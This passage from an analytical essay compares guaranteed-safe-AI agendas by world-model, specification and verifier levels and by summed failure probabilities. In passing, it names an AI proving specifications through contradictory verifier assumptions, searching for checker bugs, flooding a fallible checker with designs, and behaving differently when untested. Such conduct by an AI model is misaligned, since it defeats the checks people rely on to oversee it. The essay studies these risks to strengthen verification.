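Jonathan Shapiro put the protection profile before the level because nobody can tell from a level alone what the evaluators checked. The W, S and V levels have the same limitation. People also disagree far more about what an AI system's specification should contain than about what a login screen should do. A content-neutral comparison would avoid that dispute by ranking guarantees by reliability, without judging whether the specification requires the right thing.

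### The grades side by side

The table groups results from earlier sections that have the same three grades. It shows the best case for each, in which the tools are sound and the teams complete their planned proofs.

| World model | Specification | Verifier | Results with these grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| W5 | S3 | V9 | Formula of a single neural network; program extracted from the adding network; synthesiser software with an approved list; rule checker for an agent's commands |
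| W3 | S5 | V9 | Complete Safeguarded AI design, if AI drafts the definition of harm |
| W3 | S3 | V10 | seL4 down to its C code; CompCert; off-switch theorem |
| W3 | S3 | V9 | Compact proofs; complete synthesiser with an approved list; car with a backup controller; Scientist AI's lever game; regret bound |
| W3 | S3 | V1 | Aryal and colleagues' agent |
| W2 | S2 | V9 | Scientist AI with exact weights |
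| W2 | S2 | V6 | Scientist AI with a neural network |
| W1 | S3 | V9 | Taxiing aircraft with a generator network in place of its camera |

The ranking omits heuristic explanations and large systems trained to behave like an ideal agent because neither has a definite verifier level. It also omits the synthesiser that makes nothing harmful, which has no verifier at all.

One row ranks above another if it is at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. This rule orders 20 of the 28 pairs that the eight rows form. For example, seL4 ranks above compact proofs because both have W3 and S3, but seL4's proof has the higher verifier level.

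The other eight pairs can't be ranked. None of the top three rows ranks above another, because each leads on a different scale. Among the last four rows, the only ranking is that Scientist AI with exact weights is above the version with a neural network.

The rows contain results, not whole agendas. Safeguarded AI appears in three of them, and Tegmark and Omohundro's provable compliance in two, so we can't use the table to tell which agenda is more reliable. The table also lists a design that nobody has built alongside a kernel that people have used for years.

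### Why the levels can't be added

Adding up the three levels would give every row a single score. The neural network's formula and the Safeguarded AI design would each get 17, and seL4 would get 16.

But the levels only put approaches in order; they don't measure how far apart the approaches are. We could number the verifier levels 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 without changing their order. seL4 would then score 106 and the other two 98 each. Or, since the scales have different lengths, we could divide each level by the highest one on its scale. The neural network would then lead with 2.33, followed by Safeguarded AI with 2.21 and seL4 with 2.03. Nothing in the definitions favours one numbering over another. Averaging has the same problem, because an average is the sum divided by three.

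*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses a different scale, for verification alone, in which V1 is simulation and V5 is theorem proving. On the 2024 scale, V5 is white-box fuzzing. The numbers are arbitrary, so a buyer who sees "V5" on a certificate needs to know which scale the seller used.

Even the order on a single ladder can be questionable. On the 2026 ladder, a tool at V4 proves that nothing goes wrong within a limited number of steps, while a tool at V2 bounds the probability that something does. Suppose one engineer proves that a room stays at 50 degrees or below for 100 steps, and another proves that it does so for 10,000 steps with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. The 100-step proof ranks higher, but someone who wants to leave the heater on for a week would probably prefer the 10,000-step one.

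### Counting only the weakest level

Another simple rule is to give each guarantee the lowest of its three levels. The taxiing aircraft, which combines a V9 proof with a W1 simulator, would get a 1. The low grade is useful because the V9 alone could mislead readers, and a better verifier wouldn't help with conditions that the simulator leaves out.

The rule ranks the agendas badly. It treats a 3 on one scale as equal to a 3 on another, although W3 is two levels below the top of its scale and S3 is four levels below the top of its own. It also gives the first four rows the same grade of 3, so a verified kernel ranks the same as a game with ten levers.

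The rule also ignores real improvements. Replacing the V9 proof for the aircraft with a few ad hoc tests in the same simulator would leave the grade at 1. But if the simulator later turns out to be accurate, the proof shows that the steering stays within its margin, not just that it did so in a few tests.

The idea works better as a set of minimum levels. Dalrymple and colleagues already require V8 for a strong guarantee. A regulator could also require W3 for anything that operates near people, so that experts would have to examine the whole world model. This would exclude the taxiing proof as evidence about a real aircraft, whatever its verifier level. Minimum levels avoid the need to decide how many verifier levels one world-model level is worth, but they don't rank whatever passes.

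### Comparing what the guarantees cover

We can also compare what the guarantees cover, regardless of method. *Containment Verification* (2026) uses a scale whose two weaker levels cover tested inputs and an assumed distribution of inputs. The paper's own method represents the AI as an empty procedure in Dafny, so the verifier has to allow for every output of the permitted type.

A stricter comparison extends this idea to all three parts of a guarantee. Most of the guarantees in this field have the form "in every world in the set M, the chance of violating the specification ψ is at most p". Take two of them, with M₁, ψ₁ and p₁ in one and M₂, ψ₂ and p₂ in the other. The guarantee with M₁ is at least as strong if it meets three conditions:

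- M₁ contains every world in M₂.
- ψ₁ implies ψ₂, so any behaviour that satisfies ψ₁ also satisfies ψ₂.
- p₁ is no higher than p₂.

The weaker guarantee then follows from the stronger one without new evidence. Any world in M₂ is also in M₁, so the chance of violating ψ₁ there is at most p₁. Every violation of ψ₂ is also a violation of ψ₁, so the chance of violating ψ₂ is also at most p₁, which is at most p₂.

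The heater's original proof covers rises of 1 to 3 degrees per step. The controller heats only at 46 degrees or below, so the room would stay within the 50-degree limit even if the heater could add 4 degrees. A proof that also covers a 4-degree rise has the same specification and the same failure bound of zero but covers more worlds, so it outranks the original.

The comparison also handles empty proofs correctly. An AI can prove any specification by giving its verifier contradictory assumptions, but such a proof covers no possible world, so it ranks below any valid yes-or-no proof of the same specification.

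Many other pairs stay unranked, even for the heater:

- If the room starts at 49 degrees or below, an engineer can prove that it never passes 49. This specification is stricter than the original, but the proof doesn't cover a room that starts at 50.
- The bound of 10 per cent over 100 steps allows for a heater with occasional faults. It covers more worlds than the original proof, but its bound is higher than zero.

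A stronger specification isn't always better. If a room never goes above 10 degrees, it also never goes above 50, but the people living in it would prefer the weaker rule. We can therefore compare two guarantees without judging what their specifications require only if both have the same specification. We can then compare their worlds and bounds by logic alone.

Ranking proofs by whether one implies another works well within an agenda but badly between agendas, because their proofs cover such different properties. For the same network and photograph, a robustness proof for pixel changes of up to 8 steps ranks above one for changes of up to 2. But the rules about who may write to seL4's memory neither imply nor follow from the steering margin of a taxiing aircraft. Almost none of the 20 ordered pairs in the table would remain ordered under this comparison.

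### Adding up the chances of failure

Probabilities can be added, although levels can't. Suppose a system has a guarantee but violates its specification in the real world. At least one of these statements must then be true:

- The world model was unsound, meaning that it left out something that happened.
- The proof was faulty.
- The model and the proof were both right, and the violation was one of those that the bound allows for.

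The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So

chance of a violation in the world ≤ bound in the model + chance that the model is unsound + chance that the proof is faulty.

For example, if the three values are 0.001, 0.05 and 0.001, the total is 0.052. The 0.05 could come from a model that is wrong at most once in 20,000 steps and that engineers rely on for 1,000 steps.

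If the engineers improve the bound in the model a thousandfold, to 0.000001, the total falls by only about 2 per cent, to 0.051001. If they instead halve the chance that the model is unsound, the total falls to 0.027. For these values, even a perfect verifier would lower the total much less than a moderately better world model would.

The sum doesn't require the three chances to be independent, unlike the multiplication of failure rates for two separate safety channels. It can also rank guarantees that the levels leave unordered. Suppose two companies offer heaters with the same specification:

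| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | W1, S3, V10 | W3, S3, V9 |
| Bound in the model | 0 | 0.01 |
| Chance that the model is unsound | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Chance that the proof is faulty | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.2001 | 0.031 |

Company A has the better proof, but a buyer who accepts these numbers should prefer company B's guarantee. A's heater could still be safer, because the totals are upper limits and A's simulator may contain errors that would never overheat a room.

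The sum also shows why sharing a world model between guarantees matters. Suppose a power grid has ten controllers, each with the illustrative values above. If each has its own model, the chance that at least one violates its specification is at most 10 × 0.052 = 0.52. If all ten rely on one model, its unsoundness counts only once, and the bound is 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.07. A model that covers ten controllers has more room for mistakes, so 0.05 may be too low. But the calculation supports Dalrymple's wish for world models that many people review and reuse.

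### Who could supply the numbers

A proof supplies only the bound in the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes this family of research as aiming at systems that are guaranteed to meet their specification, or to meet it "with a probability that can be guaranteed". That probability is the bound, and a real-world figure also requires the other two numbers.

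The chance of a faulty proof is easier to estimate. Tool developers publish the bugs they find, and competitions count wrong answers. In the 2026 competition for neural network verifiers, the winner made one known error against 3,164 correct answers, an error rate of about 0.03 per cent. Undetected errors would raise this rate, and so would a capable AI that looks for bugs in the checker.

There is no comparable source for the chance that the world model is unsound. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that guarantees can help parties cooperate even when they don't trust one another, because each can audit the guarantees independently. This advantage applies mainly to the proof. Two rival governments could run the same checker, get the same result, and still disagree about whether the world model has a 1 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of leaving something out.

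Researchers may be able to measure part of this number. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to work on learned world models with a measurable abstraction error, which is the gap between a simplified model and the environment it describes. If such a model predicts a rise of 3 degrees and measurements show it is off by at most 0.5, an engineer can allow for a rise of up to 3.5. Like any measurement, this helps least in unfamiliar situations. A model with a proof from physical law, at W4, would rely less on measurement, but *The Singapore Consensus* describes such models as hard to build.

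Independent evaluators could also keep records, as insurers do. Suppose they followed 60 audited world models for several years and found that 3 had left out something that later happened. They would estimate the omission rate at 5 per cent, although with so few models the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 per cent. These records would be more useful for pumps and brakes than for a powerful AI that behaves in new ways. Even so, a buyer should trust such an estimate more than the developer's, because the developer has a reason to choose a low number.

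### A guarantee that the output is text

Trying a trivial specification tests whether a ranking can ignore the specification's content. For example, a chatbot can be proved to meet the specification "the output is text" in a few lines that anyone can follow, because the program's last step converts whatever the network produces into a string of characters.

The guarantee gets W5, S3 and V10 because the specification concerns only the program's output and the proof is readable. These grades match or exceed those of seven of the eight rows in the first table on every scale. The exception is the Safeguarded AI design, which has a higher S grade, S5.

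The failure sum gives a similar result. The bound is zero and there is no model to be unsound, so the sum is just the tiny chance that the proof is faulty.

If a chatbot's specification requires only that it produce text, the chatbot will almost certainly meet it, so a ranking based on reliability alone is correct to rate it highly. But the chatbot may also meet that specification by producing instructions for making a nerve agent. If developers can choose their own specifications, a ranking that ignores what those specifications require favours the developers who choose the least demanding ones.

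The stricter comparison avoids this result. "The output is text" doesn't imply that a room stays below 50 degrees or that a kernel protects its memory, so the comparison leaves the chatbot's guarantee unranked against the others.

A regulator could try to exclude trivial specifications by collecting examples of bad systems and requiring every specification to reject them. For heaters, these might include a controller that overheats the room and one that lets the pipes freeze. The specification "the output is text" would fail because it rejects neither. But choosing the examples means deciding what counts as bad, so the comparison would no longer be content-neutral.

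Specifications also fail in less obvious ways. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that when AI translates ordinary language into formal specifications, the results usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning. It warns that proofs built on these specifications may give false assurance.

We could add this as a fourth number in the sum. Bursuc and colleagues found faulty specifications in roughly 24% of the successes they inspected in their benchmark. Using 0.24 would raise the total in the earlier example from 0.052 to 0.292, and most of the remaining risk would come from the specification. A carefully audited specification should be much less likely to be faulty. But to estimate the fourth number at all, someone has to know what people wanted, which a content-neutral comparison is meant to avoid. Littlewood and Rushby's probability of perfection includes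 specification mistakes, so it isn't content-neutral either.

### Choosing the common specification

If every agenda had to meet the same specification, developers could no longer rank highly by promising little. The comparison between the agendas' guarantees would be neutral, but the choice of specification could decide which agenda does best.

A participant in an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues pointed out that a narrow specification needs a less detailed world model. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate. Likewise, proving that an AI never communicates outside an approved channel might not require a model of everything else the AI could affect.

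A sceptic in the same discussion doubted that this helps in the cases that matter. Engineers can already check bridges with existing tools, so a new world model is useful only for things they can't yet check. The sceptic thought such a model might have to be nearly as intelligent as the AI itself. A model that can't distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown security flaw could still be sound, but the verifier would then have to reject all code. The other participant replied that a detailed model of a narrow subject might be enough. Such a model of the human body, for instance, could show whether a new drug is poisonous, even if the AI that designed it knows about many other things.

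Both are partly right, because the required model depends on the specification. If a regulator chooses "the program never sends an unapproved sequence to the synthesiser", Provable compliance would do well, since its engineers can prove this from the code. If the regulator instead chooses "the synthesiser never contributes to anyone's death", the engineers have no adequate model. Scientist AI could at least give an estimate, because it can interpret a description of harm in ordinary language. Neither result would show that one agenda is more reliable in general.

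### Ranking by assumptions

An online commenter, fvncc, suggested a table with a row for each alignment approach and a column for each assumption it needs. People could then rank the approaches by how well grounded their assumptions are overall. Researchers would make progress by replacing broad assumptions with better-grounded ones.

Here is a small version for four of the systems in this field, leaving out the proof checker, which all the formal results need:

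| System | Chip and supporting software work as modelled | Model covers the relevant surroundings | Trained network is close enough to the ideal | People choose as modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Needed | – | – | – |
| Car with a backup controller | Needed | Needed | – | – |
| Scientist AI with a neural network | Needed | Needed | Needed | – |
| Machine trained for the off-switch game | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |

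Each row requires all the assumptions of the row above it, plus one more. But seL4 ranks first largely because its theorem covers the least about the outside world. A guarantee that the output is text would rank at least as high. Ranking by assumptions therefore also places narrow specifications higher, unless every row has the same specification.

Counting columns is also an unreliable way to rank systems, because a system's rank could improve if several of its assumptions were written as one. "The true theory is on the list" is a single assumption about Scientist AI's model of its surroundings, but it covers everything the model might have left out. The assumptions about seL4's start-up code, assembly code and caches could fill three columns, although each concerns a few hundred lines of code or a known part of the chip.

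To combine the columns fairly, we would need to know the chance that each assumption is false. The sum of these chances is an upper limit on the chance that at least one is false. This is the failure sum again, with its figures for an unsound model and a faulty proof split into smaller parts. The split can be useful because experts on chips and on human behaviour could each estimate the part they understand.

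The table is most useful for following a single agenda over time. For example, Sewell and colleagues removed seL4's assumption that the compiler was correct. The specification stayed the same, and the guarantee covered more possible worlds, including those where the compiler makes mistakes. This is progress even under the stricter comparison, and showing it requires no probability estimates.

A table could also help test the claim in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that guaranteed safe AI doesn't clearly need more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other approaches to safety. For a company that relies on tests, one column would be the assumption that its AI behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. That assumption might be harder to defend than an engineer's estimate of a car's braking distance.

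### Ranking by the risk of wrong acceptance

Another proposal ranks approaches by the risk that people accept an unsafe design because they believe it is safe. One online author recommended this for technologies that could threaten human survival, where people have more to lose from failure than to gain from success.

One way to compare approaches without using numbers is to look at how each can fail. If one approach can fail in every way that another can, and in further ways too, it is riskier. By this reasoning, an AI that learns what people care about by observing them is safer than a process in which people and AI repeatedly build more capable successors, because the successors would also have to learn what people care about and might acquire other aims as they became more capable. But the reasoning works only if the shared risk, misunderstanding what people care about, is about equally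 likely in both cases. People who build successors step by step can stop and check after each one, so they may be less likely to miss a misunderstanding.

Whether such a ranking is content-neutral depends on what "unsafe" means. If a design is unsafe when it violates its own specification, the failure sum already gives an upper limit on the risk, and the trivial specification "the output is text" scores almost perfectly. If a design is unsafe when people would consider it dangerous, that specification scores terribly, because it accepts every dangerous chatbot. The second meaning gives the more sensible ranking, but only after people have agreed on what is dangerous.

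A buyer also can't work out from the rate of wrong acceptance alone what share of accepted designs are unsafe. Suppose a checker accepts 1 per cent of unsafe designs and 90 per cent of safe ones. If 100 of 1,000 designs are unsafe, it accepts 1 unsafe design and 810 safe ones, so about 0.1 per cent of the accepted designs are unsafe. If 900 of the 1,000 are unsafe, it accepts 9 unsafe designs and 90 safe ones, or about 9 per cent. A checker that looks excellent for ordinary software could therefore leave too many unsafe designs among those it accepts when the designs come from an AI that users have good reason to distrust.

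Repeated attempts increase the chance that a fallible checker will accept an unsafe design. If each unsafe design has a 1 per cent chance of acceptance and the results are independent, a developer who submits 100 has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. An AI that searches for designs the checker will accept could submit millions. A proof checker with no relevant bug avoids this problem because it rejects every invalid proof.

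Finally, a checker that rejects every design would come first in this ranking because it never accepts an unsafe one, but it would be useless. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* looks for five qualities in a method: soundness, completeness, scalability, a specification that matches its intended meaning, and a system that stays useful. The survey found no current approach with all five. In one study it covers, checkers intercepted most unsafe actions by AI agents handling transactions, but the agents still didn't reliably complete their tasks safely. A ranking should therefore also count the tasks that a system completes safely, which requires someone to specify what completing them means.
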